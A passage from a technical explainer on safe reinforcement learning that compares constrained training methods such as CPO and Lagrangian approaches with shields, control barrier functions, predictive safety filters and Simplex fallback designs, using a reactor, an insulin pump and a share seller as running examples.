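With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted overshoot is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. But if the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so even a policy that did harm at every step would satisfy the bound. To guarantee an overshoot of at most 1 with the same γ and ε, δ would have to be about five billionths, which is two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates with the full theoretical guarantee would be too small to be practical.

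The bound still justifies keeping each new policy near the last, because it shows that overshoot shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller. But it is very weak evidence that a particular controller is safe. The working algorithm uses samples and approximations, so it does not solve the update exactly, and the bound does not cover recovery steps. Even a tight version of the bound would limit only the average cost.

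Recovery steps can also trap the policy. *SB-TRPO* gives an example in which the only rewarding route leads through a junction with one safe and one unsafe exit. The best policy goes to the junction and takes the safe exit. But a policy that has not yet learned to reliably take the safe exit can lower its cost faster by avoiding the junction. With a cost limit of zero, CPO's updates never make the policy more likely to go there, so it never gets the full reward.

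### What the benchmarks show

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot the limit or overcorrected. For example, the Lagrangian method's cost rose sharply when the four-legged robot finally learned to run. A larger comparison in 2019 found different results.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well learning programs avoid harmful mistakes, including while they train. Packt Hub counted 18 environments for this purpose and nine more for debugging. A robot moves around an arena to reach a goal or push an object, and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The hazards often lie on the way to the goal without necessarily blocking it, so the robot can earn more reward by ignoring them. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the benchmark's designers,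 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the designers' comparison.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) succeeded Safety Gym, and other benchmarks followed, including *GUARD* (2023), where results vary with the robot's body. When a point-shaped robot had to reach goals among moving hazards, the cost was 6.8 without a constraint and 2.6 with CPO. For a walking robot, CPO cut the cost only from 9.9 to 9.2. A Lagrangian method cut it to 2.5 but lost nearly half the reward.

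In *CRAX*, the broadest recent comparison, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each algorithm for 500 million steps and repeated each experiment ten times with different random starts. They counted a method as safe on a task if the final policy's average cost per run was below 25. The table shows six of the algorithms. P3O raises its penalty step by step when the policy breaks the limit. They did not test CPO, but FOCOPS is related to it.

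| Method | Safe, easiest level | Safe, middle level | Safe, hardest level | Best safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

The fixed penalty did well on the easiest tasks and badly on the others, as one would expect if a penalty weight does not carry over between tasks. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest overall but rarely earned the most reward. The differences between the constrained methods are less reliable than they look, because ordinary training settings also strongly affect the results. On one task, lowering the limit on PPO's step size raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

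Violations during training matter if the policy learns on the live system, but final scores don't show them. On the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid robot has to run below a speed limit, four constrained methods all ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. P3O learned fastest on average but also violated the limit most on nearly every task. The PID multiplier, as its designers intended, had fewer violations than the plain one on every task where either had any. On two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably because the robot had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

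*SB-TRPO* sets a harsher test, with a limit of zero. Its researchers compared their own method with ten others on seven tasks, using five random starts and 20 million training steps each. They measured the share of runs with no violation at all. These are the results for a point-shaped robot that had to reach goals among many hazards; the TRPO in two of the names is an older relative of PPO that uses a trust region:

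| Method | Runs with no violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 |

CPO was the safest of these four, but its reward was negative, so its policy was largely failing to do the task. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the available cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward. A zero limit is hard for methods built for positive limits, but it matters that even CPO touched a hazard in one run in seven. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) suggests that policies can end up too cautious or too aggressive partly because many methods rely on estimates of future cost, which are hard to get right.

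### Where constrained training fits

Like a limit on the average, these methods suit frequent, small and recoverable harms that add up, such as brief dips in glucose. *SB-TRPO* gives wear and battery use as further examples. These harms occur often enough for the algorithm to measure them at every update.

This method works poorly for events as rare as a reactor runaway. Suppose the limit is one runaway in 50,000 start-ups and each update uses 1,000 simulated start-ups. Even for a policy exactly at the limit, 98% of these batches would contain no runaways, and after each of them the algorithm would slightly lower the penalty multiplier. A batch with a single runaway would show a rate 50 times the limit, and the algorithm would raise the multiplier sharply. The multiplier would therefore depend mostly on chance. The designer can constrain something more frequent instead, such as time spent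 above 358 K, but safety then depends on how closely that measure tracks the risk of a runaway.

Defenders of constrained training have two main arguments against relying on hard blocks instead. One is that constrained training needs no model of the process. A block has to predict whether an action will lead to harm, while a constrained method only needs a record of the costs that followed. Stooke and colleagues give the example of wear on a robot, where it may be impossible to specify in advance which actions or states to forbid, so the robot has to learn to avoid the hazard.

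The other argument against blocking is that it applies the same caution everywhere. A rule that blocks every insulin dose that might cause a brief period of low glucose would leave many meals undertreated. A constrained policy can allow a few minutes of low glucose where that brings the greatest benefit and avoid them elsewhere.

The argument about models is weaker than it sounds. A pump makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so the 500 million training steps in *CRAX* would take one pump more than 4,700 years. In practice, training on that scale needs a simulator, which is itself a model. This use of a model is less demanding, though, because the algorithm only has to draw sample runs from the simulator, not prove what an action will do.

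Whether a safety filter is too cautious depends on how well it is designed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filters that leave the policy enough freedom can sharply reduce or eliminate violations during training, while matching or beating the performance of constrained methods. However, someone has to build the filter first, which is much harder for a human body or a market than for a simulated robot.

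A designer can combine a constraint in training with safeguards at run time. *SB-TRPO* recommends adding such safeguards because none of the methods it tested was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. A policy that meets its limit in training can also break it on new patients. For the pump, a constraint in training could keep everyday lows short and infrequent, while a separate check on each dose guards against the rare low that could kill.

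## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action at run time, independently of the reward, and blocks or replaces the action if it is unsafe. The check needs a model of how the process responds to actions and a safety specification that marks some states as unsafe, such as a reactor temperature of 365 K.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of attaching a shield. In pre-shielding, the shield lists the safe actions and the policy picks one of them. In post-shielding, the policy picks any action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose an insulin policy has six possible doses and the two largest are currently unsafe. A pre-shield limits the policy to the other four. With a post-shield, the policy can still select the largest dose, but the pump delivers a smaller one.

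Pre-shielding leaves the choice among safe actions to the policy, but the learning algorithm has to support a list of forbidden actions. PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that do, but some other algorithms don't. Post-shielding works with any algorithm but can disturb learning. If the policy selects a large dose and the patient does well on the smaller dose that the pump delivered, the algorithm may attribute the good result to the large dose. To prevent this, the designer can record the reward with the delivered dose.

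A post-shield also needs a rule for picking the replacement action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) suggest the action with the lowest risk, the safe action with the highest estimated reward, or a fixed action such as braking.

Training the policy with its shield in place usually makes sense. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared this with adding the shield after training, on simulated tasks that included an oil pump and a power converter. A policy trained without a shield may depend on actions that the shield blocks, so adding the shield later can reduce performance more than training with it.

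### Allowing no risk

An absolute shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the process does. To compute one, a designer treats the process as an opponent in a game. The controller picks an action, and the opponent then picks the worst result that the model allows. The calculation works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
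2. Mark any other state in which every available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new. The marked set has then reached a fixed point.
4. In each unmarked state, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. Here is an invented and much simplified version for the reactor, with two levels of cooling:

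| Temperature | Full cooling can lead to | Normal cooling can lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 K | – | – | unsafe |
| 362 K | 362 or 365 K | 365 K | marked in pass 1 |
| 359 K | 359 or 362 K | 362 or 365 K | marked in pass 2 |
| 356 K | 353 or 356 K | 356 or 359 K | full cooling only |
| 353 K | 350 or 353 K | 353 or 356 K | both permitted |
| 350 K | 350 K | 350 or 353 K | both permitted |

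The third pass marks nothing, because full cooling at 356 K keeps the temperature there or lowers it. The shield therefore blocks normal cooling at 356 K, nine degrees below the limit. A rule that checked only the next step would permit it, because the next temperature would be at most 359 K. But at 359 K even full cooling might not prevent a runaway.

Looking ahead matters even more when the controller cannot quickly reverse an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a water tank that must never run dry or overflow. After opening or closing the inflow, the controller must not change it again for three steps, so it has to stop filling well before the tank is full. Software computed the shield in under a second. Learners with and without the shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

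The computing time grows in proportion to the model's size, but the model can grow very quickly as measurements are added. Four measurements with 50 levels each give about six million states, and eight give about 39 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. For continuous commands, such as an exact coolant temperature, they often use a safety filter instead.

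### Allowing some risk

An absolute shield treats a very unlikely event the same as a likely one, so it may block every action. A probabilistic shield permits an action if its risk is low enough. Its two settings are a horizon h, which is the number of future steps it considers, and a risk limit ε.

Let m(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps of state s. The risk of taking action a in state s is

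risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × m(s′, h − 1),

which averages m over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most ε. Suppose normal cooling at 356 K has a 20% chance of leading to 359 K, where even the safest response leaves a 10% chance of a runaway. If the other outcomes carry no risk, the action's risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. A shield with ε = 0.05 permits it and one with ε = 0.01 blocks it.

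The horizon is finite because an event with a small chance at every step becomes almost certain over unlimited time. But it has to be longer than the delay between an action and its harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) tested this with an agent that chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but can lead to an unsafe state. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, but none were unsafe with a horizon of 100. Similarly, if insulin acts for four hours, a pump's shield with a horizon shorter than 48 five-minute steps could approve a second large dose because the resulting low blood sugar would occur after the horizon ends.

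Longer horizons can also reduce reward. In another of their tasks, an agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well that could drag it in. Lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### Small risks that add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. To show this, Könighofer and colleagues imagine a controller that makes four decisions in a row, each between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The designer wants the total chance of disaster to be at most 10%.

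At the first decision, the shield permits the risky action, because the controller could choose the safe action from then on and keep the total at 10%. If nothing goes wrong, the same reasoning permits the risky action at the second decision, and again at the third and fourth. A policy that takes it every time has a total risk of

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The shield could permit the risky action only once per run. Könighofer and colleagues object that this restricts the controller because of past risks that did no harm, and that such rules are hard to compute. Banning the risky action altogether works here, but in other problems such a ban can leave no permitted action even though safe policies exist. They accept the per-step limit despite its weakness.

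That weakness would be serious for an insulin pump. Suppose its shield permits any dose with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a severe low, and the pump gives five doses a day for meals and corrections. If every dose carried the full permitted risk, the patient would have about 1.8 severe lows a year, 18 times the rate of one per ten years in the earlier example.

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the total limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. An absolute shield does both when the limit is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a small counterexample that no shield can always do both when the limit is between zero and one.

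In one example, each run reaches one of two states with equal probability. Both states offer a safe action and a fatal one, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield can't distinguish these policies because it observes only the state that the run has reached. It must either permit the fatal action in both states, which allows the policy that always ends in disaster, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

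One compromise is to assume that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in the states it didn't reach. This never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. Assuming that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible in those states does guarantee it, but in the experiments this permitted no more than an absolute shield did.

Heck and colleagues get better results by deciding in advance which risks to permit. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through records of what the policy tried to do. They add each recorded choice to the permitted set only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Early additions use up the permitted risk, so the result depends on the order in which choices are considered. The method can also build the shield while the controller is operating, if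 the shield changes only between runs. Changing it during a run can let unsafe policies through.

The table gives results for several shields tested on a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety, with a limit of 20% on the chance of disaster. The per-step shield blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set amount.

| Shield | Chance of disaster | Policy's choices permitted |
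|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | all |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% |
| Per-step | 24% | about 100% |
| Built from records | 20% | 66% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |

The per-step shield made no difference here, and in many of the other tests it either did nothing or behaved like an absolute shield. When the drone acted at random, the new shields permitted 72% of its choices, the same as the absolute shield, so they are not always more permissive. They can process at least 700 decisions a second, which is more than enough for all three running cases, but they require a complete and correct model.

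### Mixing risky and safe actions

A shield that checks actions one at a time can also be too strict. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 0.5 on the average cost. The best policy takes a risky action half the time and a safe one the other half, which gives an average cost of exactly 0.5. A classic shield blocks the risky action because that action alone can exceed the limit, so the agent can never follow the best policy.

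Their method, ProSh, applies the shield to the probabilities with which the policy chooses its actions. It also keeps a risk budget, the expected cost that the policy may still incur. Suppose the budget is 10 minutes of low glucose, the policy's proposed mixture has an expected cost of 14 minutes, and the safest action has an expected cost of 2. ProSh gives the safest action a weight of

(14 − 10) / (14 − 2) = 1/3,

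and the proposed mixture the remaining 2/3. The expected cost is then exactly 10 minutes.

The objection to classic shields is sound when limiting the average harm is appropriate, as it is for the ordinary price impact of selling shares. It is weaker for the insulin pump, because a mixture can meet that limit and still concentrate the harm in a few nights.

ProSh learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action, without needing a model of the process. Its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are. If the largest error is Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 minutes allows an excess of up to 20 minutes, twice the pump's budget.

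ProSh did better in simulation than the bound suggests. On four of six robot tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training or after a few early steps. On the other two, where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average also stayed within the limit, but some individual runs exceeded it on at least one task. CPO also earned more reward on these two tasks. The proof that ProSh can find the best policy covers only processes without randomness, which excludes all three running cases.

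### When the probabilities are uncertain

Most probabilistic shields need the true probability of each outcome, which nobody knows for a human body or a market. A designer can estimate the probabilities from data, but the estimates are least reliable for rare events. For example, if no runaway occurs in 100 reactor start-ups, the estimated risk is zero, even though one could still occur.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range. If there are no runaways in 100 start-ups, the 95% range for the risk is zero to about 3.6%. The shield uses the worst combination of probabilities within the ranges, so every policy it permits meets the limit if the ranges contain the true values. The method calculates the ranges so that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true values. Narrowing the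 ranges can take a lot of data. To bring the top of the range for runaways down to one in 50,000, a designer would need about 184,000 start-ups without one.

The team tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often missed the safety target when they had little or moderate data, even though their policies earned high rewards. The robust shields met the target wherever the team could build them. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the target. The safety scores came from only 15 test runs at a time, with three random starts, so the proof is stronger evidence for the method than the experiments are.

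Brorholt and colleagues narrow the ranges while the policy trains. But a cautious shield blocks actions on which there is little data, so the agent never collects the data that might show they are safe. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, cautious shields did not produce the safest policies, because they kept the agent on the first route that looked acceptable. To counter this, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but with a patient it would remove the protection just when the controller was trying arbitrary doses.

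### The drone demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated absolute and probabilistic shields with simulated delivery drones on a grid. They trained each drone using PPO, with and without a pre-shield, rewarding it for reaching its destination and penalizing it for crashing.

In one demonstration, a delivery drone had to avoid buildings and another drone. The absolute shield's model assumed that the other drone was actively trying to collide. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded learner never crashed and found a good policy in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone, so the learner only had to work out the delivery.

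In the other demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The researchers used a horizon of 20 steps and three risk limits:

| Shield | Learned route | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to buildings | slower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | fastest, with the highest reward |
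| ε = 0 | all the way round the buildings | slower, with a lower final reward |

Lower risk limits led to fewer crashes. Allowing a little risk helped learning here because the shield blocked the worst routes but left the useful ones open. Shields can also slow learning, since visiting unsafe states sometimes teaches an agent something it can use elsewhere. A strict shield may also keep the agent from reaching the best policy.

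Pranger and Könighofer report similar results from two newer grid worlds. In the first, an unshielded agent on slippery ground beside lava earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% prevented nearly all of these falls, and the shielded agents earned high rewards early on. In the second, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid a patrolling opponent.

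These demonstrations show how well shields can work when their models are right. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the shield's model from the simulation itself, so the two are guaranteed to match. There is no such guarantee for a model of a chemical plant or a patient. Könighofer and colleagues note that researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently moved on to robots and self-driving cars.

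### What the guarantee depends on

An absolute shield guarantees safety if four premises hold:

1. The model includes everything that can happen.
2. The shield has the correct current state.
3. The specification covers every serious harm.
4. At least one safe action exists.

The reactor comes closest to satisfying the premise about the model, because engineers understand its physics well, but a fouled cooling jacket could still make the model wrong. In the simplified reactor above, if fouling meant that the temperature could rise from 356 K to 359 K even under full cooling, the calculation would mark 356 K as well. The shield would then have to block normal cooling at 353 K, which a shield computed for a clean jacket would still permit.

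For the pump, a complete model must allow for the patient skipping a meal or exercising hard after a dose. An absolute shield based on that model might block almost every meal dose. Leaving these events out would make the shield more useful, but its guarantee would no longer cover them. A probabilistic shield is more realistic if its probabilities fit the particular patient. The share seller's model is the least reliable, because other traders change their behaviour and records from calm markets are a poor guide to a crash.

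The current state is hardest to know in the reactor, because its controller has no measurement of the remaining initiator. When the state is uncertain, a shield can permit only the actions that are safe in every state consistent with the readings. If the thermometer could read 3 K too low, the simplified reactor would need full cooling at a reading of 353 K, because the true temperature might be 356 K. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) takes a less strict approach, using noisy readings to adjust how likely the policy is to choose each action. Pranger and Könighofer's software needs a function that translates sensor readings into the model's states, unless the model comes from the simulation. An error in that function would make the shield check the wrong state.

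For the insulin pump, a shield with an incomplete specification can reduce one risk while increasing another. Kwon and colleagues added a simple shield to controllers for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, which blocked insulin according to current glucose thresholds. It cut low-glucose events under CPO from 12.43% to 1.83%. But under PPO-Lagrangian it raised high-glucose events from 1.99% to 14.17%, and the time spent in the target range fell from 78.7% to 73.2%. A shield that forecast glucose achieved a better balance. The share seller's specification has a similar gap if it limits the size of each order but not how long the institution can be left holding the shares. The designer can add a deadline for completing the sale to the specification.

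Adding more harms to the specification makes it more likely that no safe action exists. The pump has no safe action after an overdose, when even stopping insulin may not prevent low blood sugar. In such states, shields usually choose the least risky action or a fixed one, such as landing a drone. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft task, the shield fell back on the least risky actions most of the time. A designer should record how often this happens, because the shield's risk limit does not hold at those steps.

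Limits on the controller's own commands satisfy all four premises most easily. To enforce a maximum order size, the share seller's shield needs to check only the size of the proposed order, and it can always send a smaller order or none.

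## Safety filters and fallback controllers for continuous processes

For commands that can take any value in a range, such as coolant temperature or insulin flow, designers often use a safety filter instead of a shield. At each step the filter receives the policy's command, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. The filter works the same way whatever the policy is. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification each time they change the policy.

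### States the process can stay in

The safe set contains every state that satisfies the safety limits at that moment, including states from which a later violation is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.

A filter therefore has to work with a smaller set, called a controlled invariant set. From every state in it, at least one available command keeps the process inside it, so the process can stay there for ever. For a car at distance d from the wall, with maximum braking a, the largest such set contains the speeds up to

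v = √(2ad).

A vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres if its speed is no more than about 28 metres per second, or 102 km/h. If it brakes half as hard, the limit is 72 km/h.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far a state is from the boundary of the safe set. It is positive inside the set and zero at the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes filters that limit how fast h may fall, with the limit tightening as the process nears the boundary.

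Take an invented tank, simpler than the reactor in the running case, that must not exceed 100 °C. Let h be the remaining margin, 100 minus the temperature, and let the margin shrink by at most 20% per step:

h(next state) ≥ 0.8 × h(present state).

At 90 °C the margin below the 100 °C limit is 10 degrees. The margin must be at least 8 degrees after the next step, so the tank may warm to at most 92 °C. From 92 °C it may rise to at most 93.6 °C, and the allowed increases keep shrinking so that the temperature never reaches 100 °C. If a disturbance pushes the tank to 102 °C, the same rule requires it to cool to 101.6 °C or less at the next step.

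The filter needs a model to turn this rule into a command. Suppose the reaction heats the tank by 6 °C per step at 90 °C, and the policy's cooling command would remove only 2 °C. The tank would reach 94 °C, so the filter raises the cooling to 4 °C, the smallest change that satisfies the rule. With several commands, the filter solves a quadratic program to find the permitted combination with the smallest total squared change. Computers solve these programs quickly, but the standard version requires equations in which each command's effect is proportional to its size.

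Many processes respond with a delay. A new coolant setting changes the jacket's temperature first and the tank's later, so it has no immediate effect on the margin. Ames and colleagues handle this with a version that also accounts for how fast the margin is already shrinking. In simulation, it kept a two-legged robot's feet on a row of stepping stones.

### When the rule becomes impossible to obey

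The rule is useful only if the equipment can carry it out. Suppose full cooling removes 8 °C per step, and heating increases by 0.5 °C per step for every degree above 90 °C.

| Temperature | Heating per step | Change with full cooling | Rise the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 6 °C | −2 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 92 °C | 7 °C | −1 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 94 °C | 8 °C | 0 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 95 °C | 8.5 °C | +0.5 °C | 1.0 °C |
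| 96 °C | 9 °C | +1 °C | 0.8 °C |

At 96 °C no command satisfies the rule, because the tank heats up by 1 °C even with full cooling. But the problem starts above 94 °C, where the tank gets hotter whatever the controller does, although the rule still permits the rise at first. A policy that always used the full allowance would go from 90 to 92, 93.6 and 94.88 °C without breaking the rule. Even with full cooling from then on, the tank would pass 100 °C five steps later.

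The filter therefore has to protect a smaller set, temperatures of 94 °C or less, with h equal to 94 minus the temperature. At 90 °C the margin is now 4 degrees, so the next temperature may be at most 90.8 °C, and the filter has to raise the cooling to 5.2 °C. Full cooling can satisfy this rule everywhere in the smaller set. However, the tank can never run between 94 and 100 °C, even before allowing for model error.

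The boundary is rarely this easy to find for a real process. Ames and colleagues suggest choosing an emergency manoeuvre, such as shutting off the initiator and cooling fully, and calculating the trajectory it would produce from each state. The lowest margin on that trajectory serves as h. If h is negative, starting the manoeuvre from that state is too late.

### Keeping a verified escape plan

A predictive filter runs this calculation during operation, and only for the state that the process is about to enter. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare several versions. The simplest, model predictive shielding, works as follows:

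1. Simulate the policy's command for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a fallback controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. Allow the command if the whole path stays in the safe set and ends in a small region where the fallback can hold the process indefinitely.
4. Otherwise, use the fallback, whose path from the present state passed the check one step earlier.

In the tank, the fallback could be full cooling for four steps, and the final region could be anything below 92 °C. The filter would then allow a command that leads to 93.6 °C, because four steps of full cooling bring the tank just below 92 °C. It would reject one that leads to 93.8 °C, even though two more steps of cooling would have been enough. A longer plan would allow more commands, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

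Kim and colleagues identify another source of needless caution. Model predictive shielding checks whether the fallback would be safe after the policy's next step, but ignores what the policy would do after that. For example, a car at a railway crossing might have braking as its fallback. Braking after one step would leave the car on the tracks, so the filter never lets it cross, even when no train is close enough to hit it if it keeps going. A method called gatekeeper also tries later switching times, and would find that the car can brake safely on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper allows the policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in additional states.

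A process can stay within its limits and still swing back and forth between them. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds conditions that make the process settle.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis extends the calculation for an absolute shield to continuous states by computing the largest controlled invariant set in advance. The resulting filter is the least restrictive possible, because it intervenes only when a command would take the process to a state from which safety could no longer be guaranteed.

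The calculation usually covers the state space with a grid, which limits it to small problems. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the practical maximum at six continuous measurements. A neural network can approximate the answer for larger problems, but its errors remove the guarantee.

| | Model | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | equations for the effect of each command | finding a valid h, usually the hard part | a small optimisation |
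| Predictive filter | a simulator that is accurate for the whole escape | a fallback and a region where it is safe | one or more simulations |
| Reachability | equations and bounds on disturbances | a very large calculation | looking up the answer |

All three have trouble with a process whose disturbances have no firm upper bound, such as a patient's glucose, because then no set is certain to contain the process. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition, which requires that from every state in the set, some policy keeps the process inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. For the pump, N could be 48 steps (four hours) and ε 0.001. The permitted risk adds up over time, as it does with a shield's limit on each action, and these values would allow about two departures a year.

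Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the set from recorded transitions, starting from a small set that the designer already trusts. Their method also requires a known list of the features that determine the probabilities, and nobody has such a list for the human body. Their proof covers a set fixed in advance, and they say that repeatedly enlarging the set with the same data, as a working controller would, needs a further argument.

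### The Simplex arrangement

Replacing the learned controller for a while is sometimes easier than correcting its commands. The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler fallback that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In the reactor, the fallback could be a tuned PI controller with a low temperature target.

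The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still recover the process. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks the set of recoverable states by the furthest the process can move in one step. Near its 94 °C boundary, the invented tank can heat by up to 8 °C in a step without cooling, so this rule would switch to the fallback above 86 °C. Simulating the learned controller's actual command allows it to stay in control at higher temperatures. At 90 °C, for example, it can safely stay in control if its next command provides at least 4 °C of cooling.

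F-16 fighter aircraft carry a system of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the threshold at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

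The designer also has to decide when to return control to the main controller. If it takes over again as soon as the state is safe, it may cause the same problem, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues note that this rapid switching, called chatter, wears out equipment. One remedy is to use separate thresholds, for example switching to the fallback at 93 °C and back at 90 °C. Another is to keep the fallback in charge until it has finished its manoeuvre or a person has approved the return.

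### When the fallback is unsafe

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that safety depends on both the fallback and the decision module working correctly. Even a faultless fallback can keep the process safe only if it takes over in certain states. In the tank at 95 °C, for example, full cooling is the right response but still fails.

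One solution is to check the fallback's plan as well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system continues with the last plan that passed. This lets designers use a powerful fallback that they could not verify beforehand. In one case study, neural networks kept a group of simulated F-16s from colliding even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands. The method still needs a safe plan to start with, and a disturbance larger than the model allows for can make a stored plan unsafe.

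A designer can also provide several fallbacks, since one that is safe in one state may be harmful in another. Stopping insulin, for example, suits a patient whose glucose is falling but not one whose ketones are rising. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), layered designs with more than one fallback can also reduce needless caution. But the decision module then has to determine which fallback works from the current state, which for an insulin pump requires measuring ketones as well as glucose.

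If no fallback is trustworthy, it may be better not to intervene. The requirements for the F-16 system rank "do no harm" above preventing collisions. The system stays off when equipment it relies on has failed, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying off works because a pilot is normally still flying the aircraft. Nobody can take over from a pump while the patient is asleep, so its designer has to choose in advance the least harmful action for when no fallback is trustworthy.

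### Does filtering cost performance?

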